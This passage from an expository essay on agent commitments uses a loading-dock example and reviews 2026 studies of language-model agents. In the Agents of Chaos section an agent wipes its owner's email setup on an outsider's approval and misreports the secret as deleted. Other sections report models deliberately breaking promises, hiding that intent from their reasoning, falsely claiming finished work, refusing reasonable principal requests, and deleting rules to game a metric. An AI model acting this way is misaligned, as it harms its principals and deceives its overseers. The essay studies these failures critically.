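| Llama-3.1-8B | 32%, 25% | 61%, 56% | 64%, 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4%, 8% | 64%, 21% | 31%, 25% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21%, 49% | 58%, 24% | 36%, 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0%, 0% | 28%, 1% | 17%, 17% |

The last column shows how often a model failed to keep a promise that nobody had cancelled, and some of the unauthorised releases must be failures of this kind. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had tried to cancel them as when the wrong person had, so it seems to have forgotten them rather than obeyed the wrong person. All of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures in that column came from promises to post an announcement. The model reasonably asked for the text of the announcement, but the script never supplied it.

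Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly lost track of cancellations. When the creditor called off a booking, Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge this and reply that it would not book the room, then book it anyway a few turns later when the agenda became final. It made this kind of error in 69% of the episodes in which the creditor had cancelled directly.

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol remembered cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. Without the policy, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of episodes, respectively, after an ordinary colleague cancelled it directly, and in 97% and 100% after the manager did. GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful with less direct messages from colleagues. It checked with the creditor after 92% of a colleague's hints and 89% of a colleague's second-hand reports, but it never checked a report from the manager.

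Nearly every model also let a bystander revive a cancelled promise. Without the policy, five of the six models acted on a colleague's "go ahead after all" in 67% to 100% of episodes, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%. Most of the five acted immediately, before the original condition held.

### What a policy repairs

The one-paragraph policy allows only the person who made a request, or someone that person has named, to cancel it. A manager does not automatically have this authority. If someone without it tries to cancel a request, the assistant must check with the requester.

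This was enough to make Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol ask the creditor instead of dropping the promise. Accuracy rose from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50% to 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol, under a strict measure that also requires the assistant to tell the creditor about certain cancellations. But Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma kept carrying out promises the creditor had cancelled, and GPT-6 Luna did so more often than before.

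To find out why, Wei and colleagues showed the models a note after every message, taken directly from the script, that listed the open commitment and the name of the person it was owed to. This reduced unauthorised releases in most models, but overrides rose from 53% to 74% for Gemma and from 21% to 37% for GPT-6 Luna. The note still listed the commitment as open after the creditor had cancelled it, and the models acted on the note. When the researchers added a line recording the release, overrides fell to 32% and 3%. The models therefore needed both a rule about who may release a promise and a record of any release.

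Letting a model reason before answering had mixed effects. Gemma's overrides fell from 53% to 9%, but without the policy its unauthorised releases rose, so its overall accuracy fell slightly. It recalled the conversation better but then followed whoever had spoken last.

### A ledger of promises

In ordinary use nobody can give an agent the correct record of its promises, so Wei and colleagues had five of the models keep their own. Each model had one tool for recording a promise and the person it was owed to, and another for marking the promise as open, released, done or on hold. The model could also note who had caused a change in status, and it saw its record again after every message. The researchers left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it had made no overrides to correct.

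Without the policy, the ledger cut overrides from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma and from 21% to zero for GPT-6 Luna. But the instructions did not say who could release a promise, and in 42% to 85% of the relevant episodes the models recorded cancellations from people who had no authority to make them. The models then acted on these cancellations. Once promises that Gemma would have dropped anyway are subtracted, its unauthorised releases rose from 11% to 55%.

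Combining the ledger with the policy gave better results than the policy alone:

| Model | Strict accuracy with the policy | With the policy and the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49% | 83% |

Only GPT-6 Luna's improvement exceeded the statistical uncertainty. The researchers wrote the first entry in each ledger, so the test does not show whether the models would have recorded the promise themselves.

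The experiment has other limits. The workplace is artificial and English-speaking, and only the creditor answers questions. An assistant that asked a colleague to clarify a claim got no reply and often held off, which counted as dropping the promise. The two Qwen models differed in numerical precision as well as size, so size may not explain the whole difference between them. GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether an assistant had asked or informed the creditor. It agreed closely with a human about asking but less well about informing, where it was more lenient than the human, so the strict accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high.

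The speakers were also colleagues with no reason to lie, but at the dock F would gain if R believed that R's customer could wait. R's ledger should therefore record who released each promise, and R should accept a release only from its customer or the customer's delegate. If F passes on a message that the customer no longer needs the pallets by noon, R has to confirm this with the customer.

### When to reconsider and whom to tell

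R may have reasons to think again about its promise even if nobody has released it. Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions*, calls the rules for doing so conventions. In his scheme, a commitment is a pledge to follow a course of action, and a convention lists the circumstances in which the agent should reassess the pledge and what it should do then. He takes an example from a model of intention by Cohen and Levesque. An agent committed to a goal should consider dropping the commitment in three cases:

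- It believes it has achieved the goal.
- It no longer believes the goal is achievable.
- It no longer has the motive that led it to adopt the goal.

Cohen and Levesque built the conditions for reconsidering a commitment into the definition of commitment. Jennings objects that their model cannot describe an agent that fanatically pursues a goal it believes it cannot achieve. Putting the conditions in a separate convention lets designers change when agents reconsider without changing the definition.

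The convention suits an agent's private goals better than its promises. F's $75 offer changes R's motives, but the customer's claim to 40 pallets doesn't depend on R's motives. If an agent's motives change or it loses the means to keep a promise, that is only a reason to seek a release or prepare to pay.

A convention also specifies what an agent does after reassessing a commitment. For a promise, this should include telling those who rely on it what the agent has decided. R should tell its customer first, since the customer may have booked staff to unpack the pallets at noon. If R does so at nine, the customer has three hours to make other plans. F also needs to know as soon as R decides, because F's own delivery depends on whether R will leave the bay.

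Language models rarely give such notice unless instructed to. Wei and colleagues tested a policy that required the assistant to tell the creditor when a delegate had cancelled on the creditor's behalf. No model did this in more than 19% of cases without the policy, and the rate with it ranged from 16% for Qwen3.5-9B to 88% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### An agent that kept the wrong person's secret

An agent that has promised something to an outsider may find that keeping the promise would harm its principal. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers tried to make agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a chat channel and the ability to run commands. One agent, Ash, used the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris.

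Natalie, another researcher, asked Ash whether it could keep a secret. It agreed, within limits, and she emailed it a fictional password. Ash later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed partial solutions, which she rejected. It eventually mentioned that it could reset the whole email account on its machine, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved. Ash asked her to confirm, she did, and it wiped its email setup.

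The reset cut Ash off from its email without protecting the secret, and Chris had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but it had deleted only the setup on its own machine, and Chris could still see the message in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The next day, when Chris asked it to summarise and post about what had happened, Ash published a long account that drew more attention to the secret's existence.

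Natalie could have released Ash from its promise of secrecy, or changed her password and made the email harmless, as Shapira and colleagues suggest. But the right to release an agent from a promise does not include authority over everything the agent might use to keep it. The email account served Chris, so Ash asked the wrong person for confirmation. A suitable convention would have stopped Ash earlier, when it found that it could not delete the email. Ash should then have told Natalie that it could not do what she wanted, and asked Chris before touching the account.

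Shapira and colleagues say that the episode is consistent with a tension between obedience and secrecy but does not prove that Ash faced a conflict of values. Ash may simply have failed to foresee what the reset would do. The researchers set out to find weaknesses, not to measure how common they are, so the case shows only that such a failure can happen. Other agents in the trial also did much of what outsiders asked, and in one exchange Ash gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him.

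Instructing an agent to be loyal to its owner may also cause problems. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models as agents that acted for one person while talking to another, and in some cases also had to protect a third party's confidences. Nine models failed in less than 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own principals, such as summarising the principal's notes. Li and Shi tried prompts and further training, but refusals rose as leaks fell. Li has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate on customers' behalf.

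### Contracts with a price for leaving

R's $40 penalty can serve as a punishment for breaking the contract or as the price of leaving it. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) proposed contracts in which the penalty is openly a price. A levelled commitment contract specifies the work, the payment and a penalty for each side. Either side can end the contract at any time, for any reason, by paying its penalty to the other. The size of the penalty determines how binding the commitment is, from not at all at zero to almost fully when the penalty is high.

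The usual alternative is a contingency contract, which lists the events that would change what each side owes. Sandholm and Lesser point out that agents can't foresee every event, and the list grows very quickly when combinations of events matter. Sometimes only one side can observe an event, and that side may lie about it. If R's contract excused delay when the lorry broke down, the customer would have to take R's word for the breakdown. A price for leaving avoids this problem because R pays it whatever the reason.

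The worked example is abstract, but it would fit a shop that hires a carrier for $52.50. The shop can leave the contract by paying $30, and the carrier can leave by paying $20. After signing, the shop will find another carrier at a price between $0 and $100, and the carrier will find another job that pays between $0 and $110. Every amount in each range is equally likely. Neither can see the offer the other receives.

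The shop and the carrier could not agree on a fixed price under an ordinary binding contract, because the shop would expect to pay $50 on average if it waited for its other offer, and the carrier would expect to earn $55 if it waited for its own. Under the levelled contract, the shop's expected cost falls to about $45.80 and the carrier's expected income rises to about $61.70. Each gains because it can take an unusually good outside offer and receives compensation when the other side does the same.

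One might expect the carrier to leave for any job that pays more than $72.50, which is the contract price plus its $20 penalty. But if the shop leaves first, the carrier is free, pays nothing and collects $30. Suppose the carrier has to decide first and has an offer of $80:

- If it leaves, it earns $80 and pays $20, which gives it $60.
- If it stays, there is a 22.5% chance that the shop finds a price below $22.50 and leaves. The carrier then takes the $80 job and collects $30, for a total of $110. Otherwise it does the shop's job for $52.50. Its average is about $65.40.

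So the carrier stays, even though the other job would pay it more after the penalty. In general, if ρ is the contract price, a the shop's penalty, b the carrier's penalty and p the chance that the shop leaves, the carrier should leave only for an offer above:

ρ + (b + pa) / (1 − p)

With these numbers the threshold is about $87. If both sides must decide at the same time, both hesitate, and they may remain in a contract that each would pay to escape. Sandholm and Lesser prove that levelled contracts can still beat binding ones despite this, if there is some chance of a good enough outside offer. Their proof assumes that each side knows how likely the other's offers are and that whoever leaves pays.

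R's contract with its customer works in much the same way, with F's $75 as the outside offer. R gains by leaving because the offer is more than the $40 it must pay to leave. Suppose the customer could also leave by paying $30, and R had heard that the customer was talking to another supplier. R would then prefer to wait, because if the customer left first, R would collect $30 instead of paying $40 and could still take F's $75. But F's offer is worth nothing after ten o'clock, so R can't wait for long.

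Excelente-Toledo, Bourne and Jennings (2001), in *Reasoning About Commitments and Penalties for Coordination Between Autonomous Agents*, combined penalties for leaving a commitment with reassessment. Their agents could choose between total, partial and loose commitments, with different kinds of penalty, and revise both the commitment and the penalty as circumstances changed.

### When the penalty does not match the loss

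Sandholm and Lesser's result is about what both sides can expect when they sign a contract. They note that when an agent actually leaves, the other side may lose more than the leaver gains, even after the penalty. At the dock, whether this happens depends on how closely each penalty matches the customer's loss.

Suppose late pallets would cost R's customer $300 instead of $60. The agents' penalties are unchanged, so F still pays R $75 to wait. The deal now causes a loss of $300, whereas making F late would have cost F's customer only $200. R gains $35 after paying its $40 penalty, and its customer is $260 worse off after receiving it.

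If each penalty equalled the customer's real loss, R would owe $300 for being late and F would owe $200. R would then have more to save than F, so it would pay F to wait. Under Zeuthen's rule R would pay $150, leaving F $50 out of pocket after compensating its customer in full. If F paid R to wait instead, they would split a saving of only $200, and the same rule would leave R $200 and F $100 out of pocket. Both agents would therefore prefer the first deal, which also causes the smaller customer loss.

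| R's customer would lose | R's penalty | F's customer would lose | F's penalty | Who is late | Loss before compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | $200 | $150 | R | $60 |
| $300 | $40 | $200 | $150 | R | $300 |
| $300 | $300 | $200 | $200 | F | $200 |
| $60 | $300 | $200 | $150 | F | $200 |

A penalty can also be too high, as the last row shows. If R owed $300 for a delay that cost its customer only $60, R would pay F to wait, and F's customer would lose $200 so that R's customer could avoid losing $60.

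Setting the right penalty is difficult because the customer knows its own losses better than R does. If R agreed to pay whatever loss the customer named, the customer would have a reason to exaggerate. R could discourage this by charging more for deliveries with a higher penalty.

Alternatively, the contract could set no penalty for leaving and require R to get a release from the customer. The customer would then decide whether F's money covered its loss. A customer facing a loss of $300 would refuse, because F would pay no more than the $150 it could save. A customer facing a loss of $60 would accept any offer above $60. But the customer would have to answer before ten, and if it knew F's penalty, it might hold out for nearly the whole $150. A penalty needs no answer from the customer, but it protects the customer only if someone can make R pay.

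## Making a settlement hold without an enforcer

Suppose R and F settle the morning's clash without money, by agreeing that R will leave the bay at ten today and F will give way when they clash on a later morning. At ten, R's driver still has 20 pallets on the lorry. If he leaves, ten of them will be late and R will owe its customer $40. If he keeps unloading until eleven, R will owe nothing, but F's delivery will be late. Nobody can order him out, so R needs a reason of its own to keep the agreement.

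### What future dealings are worth

R's reason may be that it wants F to keep cooperating. Suppose the firms clash once a week, cooperation is worth $10 to R in each later week, and F will never cooperate again if R stays in the bay. If δ is the value R places today on a dollar due next week, the cooperation that R would lose is worth:

10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ / (1 − δ)

Leaving pays if the lost cooperation would be worth at least $40. This requires δ ≥ 0.8, meaning that R values each week at 0.8 or more of the week before. R therefore leaves at δ = 0.9, where the lost cooperation would be worth $90, but stays at δ = 0.7, where it would be worth about $23.

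δ also depends on the chance that the firms will meet again. If R were perfectly patient but F had a 25% chance each week of moving to another dock, δ would be 0.75. Future cooperation would be worth only $30, and R would stay.

Rare clashes have a similar effect. Suppose R values each week at 0.95 of the week before. Cooperation is worth $190 if the firms clash every week, but only about $34 if they clash every fifth week, because δ from one clash to the next is then 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

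An agreement can collapse if both firms know which round will be the last. If F's lease ends in November, whoever has to give way on the last morning has nothing to lose by refusing. Both firms can foresee this, so neither has a reason to give way the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week, back to today. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, therefore treats it as crucial that the players do not know when their dealings will end.

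F can also respond only to defaults it discovers. Suppose the firms have agreed that perishable goods go first, and R can save $40 by falsely claiming to carry some. If δ is 0.9 and F discovers 40% of such lies, R expects to lose 40% of $90, or $36, so it still expects to gain $4 by lying.

Finally, R has to believe that F would stop cooperating, although this would cost F something too. A permanent break is also harsh if R's driver left late only because a forklift failed, and a shorter one may be enough. With δ at 0.9, five weeks without cooperation would cost R about $37 and six weeks about $42, so six would deter R.

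### Agents that monitor one another

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) presents a way for agents to share the work of finding violations. Its example is a website where agents post content and a norm forbids, for instance, copyrighted images. Checking a post takes effort, so no agent will do it without a reward.

The agents pay each other in tokens, which they can spend only on posting, at one token per post. An agent that checks a post earns tokens only if it finds a violation. The reward is 1/b tokens, where b is the share of posts that break the norm. If one post in five breaks the norm, an agent earns five tokens for each violation it finds, or one token per check on average. Agents volunteer to monitor when their tokens fall below a threshold.

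The total number of tokens has to stay roughly right, because nobody needs to monitor if agents have too many, and agents cannot post if they have too few. The tokens therefore pass between randomly chosen agents instead of through a central fund, which might run out or give out too many.

This arrangement can catch every violation if agents break the norm only by accident, but Alechina and colleagues prove that it cannot if agents break the norm deliberately. If monitors caught every violation, no agent would attempt one. The monitors would then have nothing to find, so they would claim to have checked posts without checking them, and agents would again benefit from breaking the norm.

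The alternative is to check only some posts. If a successful violation is worth κ times as much as an honest post, and a post that fails a check is worth nothing, the system checks a share of 1 − 1/κ. When κ is 2, it checks half the posts. A violation is then equally likely to be worth two honest posts or nothing, so on average it is worth the same as one honest post. The designer can make violations as rare as desired but can't eliminate them, because monitors have a reason to check only if there are some violations to find. If the target is one violation in a hundred posts, the reward for finding one is 100 tokens.

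The users supply the tokens and work that monitoring requires. Alechina and colleagues do not rely on fines because an agent could leave without paying and return under another name. They also consider collusion, in which one agent breaks the norm so that another can collect the reward. Randomly choosing both the monitor and the agent that pays it removes the expected gain from colluding.

But the arrangement can fail if everyone expects everyone else not to monitor, since no agent then gains by volunteering. In the basic version, a single agent that lies about the token balances can also stop the whole system. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the prediction. With 100 agents it deviated about ten times as much, which Alechina and colleagues think may still be tolerable.

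R and F are too few for this, but a port with hundreds of firms could use it to check claims that a load is perishable. An inspector could photograph the load, and the port's booking system could refuse a false claim before the lorry reached the bay. A promise to leave at ten is harder to protect, because nobody can tell that R has broken it until F is already waiting.

### Sanctions and who pays for them

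Once the agents discover that one of them has defaulted, somebody has to respond. In Singh's ocean project, a member who misused a borrowed instrument might have to replace it, and one who published joint results too early might have to retract them. But these sanctions, like expulsion, come from the organisation.

If the peers have to impose sanctions themselves, each may leave the job to the others. Suppose ten firms share the dock and one of them, R, keeps breaking its agreements. Another firm could refuse to exchange slots with R for a month, which would cost it $20, and R's improved behaviour would save each of R's nine peers $10. Together they would save $90, but the firm that acted would be $10 worse off.

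The firms could pay whoever acts, as Alechina and colleagues pay their monitors, or choose a sanction that benefits the victim. For example, if R stays in the bay after ten, F could take R's next slot. This gives F a reason to act, but also a reason to accuse R falsely, so the other firms need to see evidence before they honour F's claim.

They also need to be able to excuse a default. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher breaks an agreement by telling the press about a severe algal bloom hidden below the surface of a bay. The sanctioning process absolves her because she was protecting public health. Firms at the dock might likewise excuse R for staying in the loading bay if its lorry was leaking a dangerous chemical and could not safely move.

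### Reputation and new names

Reputation can deter R from defaulting even if R rarely meets F. With δ at 0.7, future cooperation with F was worth only about $23 to R. If a second firm's cooperation were worth the same and would also end after a default, R would lose about $47 by defaulting, enough to make leaving worthwhile.

The other firms have to learn what happened, through gossip or a public record, and decide whom to believe. F might report a default that never occurred to weaken a rival. Even an accurate record may mislead if it lists broken agreements without the reasons.

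A bad reputation also deters little if an agent can discard it. If R's owner can register a new agent under another name for $5, defaulting to save $40 still leaves the owner $35 ahead. Alechina and colleagues deal with this by giving newcomers no tokens, so an agent that returns under a new name has to monitor others or wait to receive tokens at random before it can post again. At the dock, the firms could require a newcomer to give way several times before anyone gave way to it.

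A new name should cost an agent more than it can gain by abandoning its old one. However, honest newcomers also have to bear this cost, and a high entry cost may protect established firms from competition. Firms could instead attach reputations to the agents' principals, since a retailer cannot change its legal identity as easily as its software. This works only if firms can verify which principal each agent belongs to.

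### Deposits and self-executing contracts

R can also give F security that doesn't depend on future dealings. Suppose R puts down a $50 deposit before nine. R gets the money back if its lorry leaves the bay by ten, and otherwise F receives it. Staying would save R $40 but cost it $50, so R leaves even in the last round, when it never expects to see F again.

In a self-executing contract, a program holds the money and pays it out when it receives evidence that a condition has been met. Neither side can change the program. This arrangement can also deal with the problem of who goes first when F has promised R $75 to wait. F pays the money into the program at nine, and the program passes it to R once a camera at the gate records that R has left.

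The code does part of a governor's job, but it controls only the money it holds. It can pay F $50 but cannot move R's lorry. If R's customer offered R an extra $60 to deliver on time, R would stay and forfeit the deposit. A larger deposit would prevent this, but it would tie up more of R's money and might make R move even when staying was better for everyone. Choosing the amount is much like choosing a contract penalty.

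The program may also pay the wrong firm if the camera fails. F might have its driver block the gate until R's time runs out and then collect the $50. Sending forfeited deposits to a charity would remove this temptation, but F would then get no compensation when R really did default. A program that checks only the departure time also cannot excuse R because of a chemical leak, unless the firms wrote that exception into the contract.

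Agents can take part in the design. In *CoopEval*, each agent proposes a contract, such as one under which players share what they gain when another player gives up some of its own payoff to cooperate. The agents then vote for the proposals they find acceptable, with ties broken at random. With only two agents, each might approve only its own proposal, so R and F would often end up with a contract picked at random.

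### Whether language-model agents keep their promises

Three studies published in 2026 tested language models with promises that nobody enforced. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six single-round games, across a range of situations. In one game, players contribute tokens to a pool that grows by half and is then divided equally. The researchers told a model what it and the other players had publicly promised, then asked what it would do.

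On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of situations, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

The models had not chosen these promises and were told to maximise their own payoff. They might take promises they chose themselves more seriously. When most models broke a promise, their explanations usually did not acknowledge it. This may be because the researchers had asked for only brief reasoning, but F still could not rely on finding a plan to cheat in R's written reasoning.

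In Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, the models made their own announcements and met repeatedly. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, an agent planned privately, announced what it would do and then chose its action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how far it trusted the others. When all five agents used the same model, the share of broken announcements varied greatly between games:

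| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, in a game where the least effort sets everyone's reward | 96.7%, when splitting a restaurant bill |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, in the same effort game | 61.9%, when one player has to volunteer |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when fishing in a shared lake | 98.6%, when choosing whether to visit a crowded bar |

Repeating the game made some agents more honest. In the restaurant game, where an expensive order shifts part of its cost to the others, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2's rate stayed above 90% throughout. In the game where agents had to find a volunteer, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to more than 30%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had usually written in their private plans that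 they would deviate.

Groups that mixed models had a different problem. When one Llama agent shared a restaurant bill with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. The gap lasted for all ten rounds. Unlike the Claude agents, the Llama agent behaved as if the others' announcements were binding. If R and F used different models, they might interpret the same words differently, and one might rely on a settlement that the other did not regard as fixed.

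Nobody had accepted these announcements or offered anything in return, so they were not agreements. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) studies something closer to a commercial settlement. In its simulation, a customer and a supplier carry out a catering contract over eleven weeks, alternating payments and deliveries. The researchers prepared 180 contracts and had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol play each side against programs with fixed strategies, in 4,860 games in total.

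One of these programs kept its side of the contract unless the model broke it first. As suppliers against this program, Claude broke the contract in 41.7% of games, GPT in 28.9% and Gemini in 16.1%. A scripted supplier that tried to comply failed to do so in only 2.8%. As a customer, GPT broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. It did about 6.5% better than a scripted customer that complied.

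The models broke easier contracts about as often as difficult ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of their reasoning, 93.6% of the customers' breaches appeared deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the suppliers'. One Claude supplier delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then stopped. The repeated-dealing condition predicts this behaviour in an agent that sees the end of the contract approaching.

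The models also stopped complying when they played against a program that never performed its part, in at least 89.5% of the games in which they had the chance. This makes the threat to end cooperation more believable, although Claude as a supplier was slow to stop and lost money before it did.

The rate of unprovoked breaches fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when Sajja and colleagues told the models not to default first, or that they would deal with the same partner again. But the models also earned less, so a principal may prefer to leave such instructions out, and F cannot see what the retailer has told R. The test used scripted partners and did not allow renegotiation, so two language models might behave differently with each other. Still, the results suggest that F should not pay R the full $75 before R leaves the bay, and that R should not leave before F's money is secure.

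### Signs that a settlement is failing

A settlement may begin to fail before anyone openly rejects it. One sign is that agents keep their promises while they still expect something in return, then withhold the last payment or delivery. If R leaves the bay on time in every week of a contract but the last, its earlier record is a poor guide to what it will do when the firms stop dealing with each other.

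An agent may also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a program scores well without doing what its designer intended. If every lorry at the dock starts carrying a single crate of yoghurt, the firms are probably using the rule for perishable goods to jump the queue.

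Reported violations may fall because the agents are behaving better or because the monitors have stopped checking. To find out which, an observer can compare the reports with an independent record, such as the gate camera's. The agents' own accounts are less reliable, because Tang and colleagues point to several studies in which agents claimed to have finished work when they hadn't, or wrote reports that differed from their activity logs.

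Better promise-keeping can also hide a loss of cooperation. When GPT and Claude shared a restaurant bill in Shi and colleagues' experiment, both at first promised to order cheap meals and then ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they were honestly announcing that they would order expensive meals, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs had not improved. R could similarly achieve a perfect record of promise-keeping by no longer promising to leave early, so F should also count how often R gives way.

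One late departure may be an accident, and establishing a pattern can take a long time. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested software that records agents' actions in a log they cannot secretly alter and looks for lasting changes in their behaviour. In simulations with deliberately disruptive agents, the software took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation. If each weekly clash at the dock counted as one step, the same delay would be more than 16 months. The software also had a supervisor that could change the agents' rewards or behaviour, and R and F have no such supervisor.

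## Agents that write their own rules

Suppose R and F have agreed that perishable goods go first at the dock, and that their agents may change this rule without asking anyone at the two firms. If the dock gets a second bay, the agents can drop the rule that afternoon instead of waiting for two managers to meet. But when the rule conflicts with R's promise to its customer, R can also try to end the conflict by getting rid of the rule.

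Deleting rules may be the easiest way for R to resolve a clash, and the worst for everyone else. If the retailer judges R by the number of clashes it leaves unresolved, R can reduce that number to zero by deleting rules, but F's food will spoil as quickly as before. A program that checks whether R obeys its rules will find nothing wrong, because R obeys all the rules that are left.

The agents also need to decide when an amendment takes effect. Suppose they replace "perishable goods first" with "earlier promise first" after F has promised a delivery relying on the old rule. If the new rule applies at once, F loses a slot that it had good reason to count on. The agents can avoid this by applying each amendment only to deliveries promised after it. They also need to number the versions so that both know which one applies to a given delivery.

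### Rules for changing rules

Suppose ten firms share the dock, and seven must vote for any change to the priority rule. The seven-vote requirement is also a rule, and if a simple majority can change it, six firms can lower the requirement to six votes and then abolish the priority rule. A third rule could protect the requirement, but that rule would need protection too.

The philosopher Peter Suber designed a game called Nomic around this problem in 1982. A move in Nomic is a proposal to change the rules. Some rules start out immutable, and the players must vote unanimously to make one of them mutable before they can amend it. They can change the rule that requires unanimity in the same way.

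The United States Constitution has a similar gap. Under Article V, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. But the article does not expressly forbid the other states from first repealing that protection by ordinary amendment and then reducing the state's vote. Lawyers disagree about whether this would be valid.

The ten firms could make the seven-vote requirement apply to itself, so that changing it also takes seven votes. That closes the gap as long as the firms treat the requirement as binding. If four of them reject the result of a vote, no court at the dock can rule against them, and the dock then has two sets of rules. Without a governor, the last rule in the series holds only as long as the agents accept it.

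Requiring unanimity makes rejection less likely but change much harder. If each of the ten firms has a 90% chance of supporting a useful amendment, independently of the others, all ten will support it only about 35% of the time, while at least seven will support it about 99% of the time. Two agents, such as R and F, don't have this choice, because a majority of two is both of them.

### Three networks that never settle

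Even if every agent changes only its own rules, and is entitled to, the combined rules may have no stable outcome. The clearest example is the Internet, which consists of thousands of separately run networks belonging to service providers, companies and universities. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which route it uses to reach a destination. A neighbour compares the routes it has received, picks one under its own policy and announces that choice in turn. A policy can favour a longer route over a shorter one. Networks can keep their policies secret, and no authority sets policies for all of them.

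Griffin and Wilfong's *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* gives an example called Bad Gadget, in which networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to the same destination. Network 1's first choice is to reach the destination through 3's direct link, 2's is through 1's, and 3's is through 2's. Each network's second choice is its own direct link.

If the networks reconsider one at a time, their choices can change like this:

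| Event | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| 1 switches | Through 3 | Direct | Direct |
| 3 switches | Through 3 | Direct | Through 2 |
| 1 switches back | Direct | Direct | Through 2 |
| 2 switches | Direct | Through 1 | Through 2 |
| 3 switches back | Direct | Through 1 | Direct |
| 1 switches | Through 3 | Through 1 | Direct |
| 2 switches back | Through 3 | Direct | Direct |

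Network 1 switches back the first time because network 3 has stopped using its direct link, which makes the route through 3 longer than 1 will accept. Networks 3 and 2 later switch back for the same reason. The last row is the same as the second, so the six switches between them repeat forever. If all three networks reconsider at the same time, they all leave their direct links, which removes the routes they were switching to, so they all return.

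No other order would help, because no arrangement of routes satisfies all three networks' preferences. Each network prefers to go through its neighbour if the neighbour is using its own direct link, and otherwise uses its own. Direct and indirect routes would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks. Four networks in such a ring could settle.

None of the three networks has made a mistake or broken a promise, and checking them in pairs would not reveal the conflict. Without network 3, for example, network 1 would keep its direct link, network 2 would go through network 1, and neither would change its route. The conflict arises only with all three, just as R's three 1.2-hour jobs conflict only when all of them must fit into a three-hour morning.

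A milder problem can arise when two networks, 1 and 2, each prefer to go through the other. There are then two stable outcomes, one in 1's favour and one in 2's. The networks can keep switching back and forth if they always act at exactly the same time, but they settle as soon as one acts alone.

A set of rules can also work for years and become unstable when something breaks. In an invented case that Griffin and Wilfong consider fairly plausible, three networks reach a popular website through a fast fourth network, and each has a backup rule in case it loses its link to the fourth. One administrator wrote a backup rule loosely after hearing that the fourth network might change its identifying number. Another network's overworked staff had not updated a rule they had never needed. When the fast network loses its own link to the website, the backup rules form the same ring as in Bad Gadget,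 with a slow network at its centre, even though nobody has changed a rule that day.

Agents that write their own rules could run into this problem more often than network administrators do, because they can revise their rules in seconds. Slowing them down does not solve the problem. Some networks already penalise routes that change too often, but Griffin and Wilfong point out that this only slows the oscillation. The penalties also don't let administrators tell whether a policy conflict or a faulty cable is causing the changes.

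### How hard it is to detect the problem

If all the networks published their policies, a program could look for a stable arrangement before anyone used them. It could easily test any one arrangement by checking whether any network would switch, but the number of arrangements makes the search difficult. Bad Gadget has sixteen ways of connecting all three networks to the destination without a loop. Ten networks that all had links to one another and to the destination would have 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion, though their policies might exclude many of these.

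Griffin and Wilfong proved that the general problem is NP-complete, even for a single destination, so no known method solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) proves the same for a simpler model that leaves out most of BGP's details.

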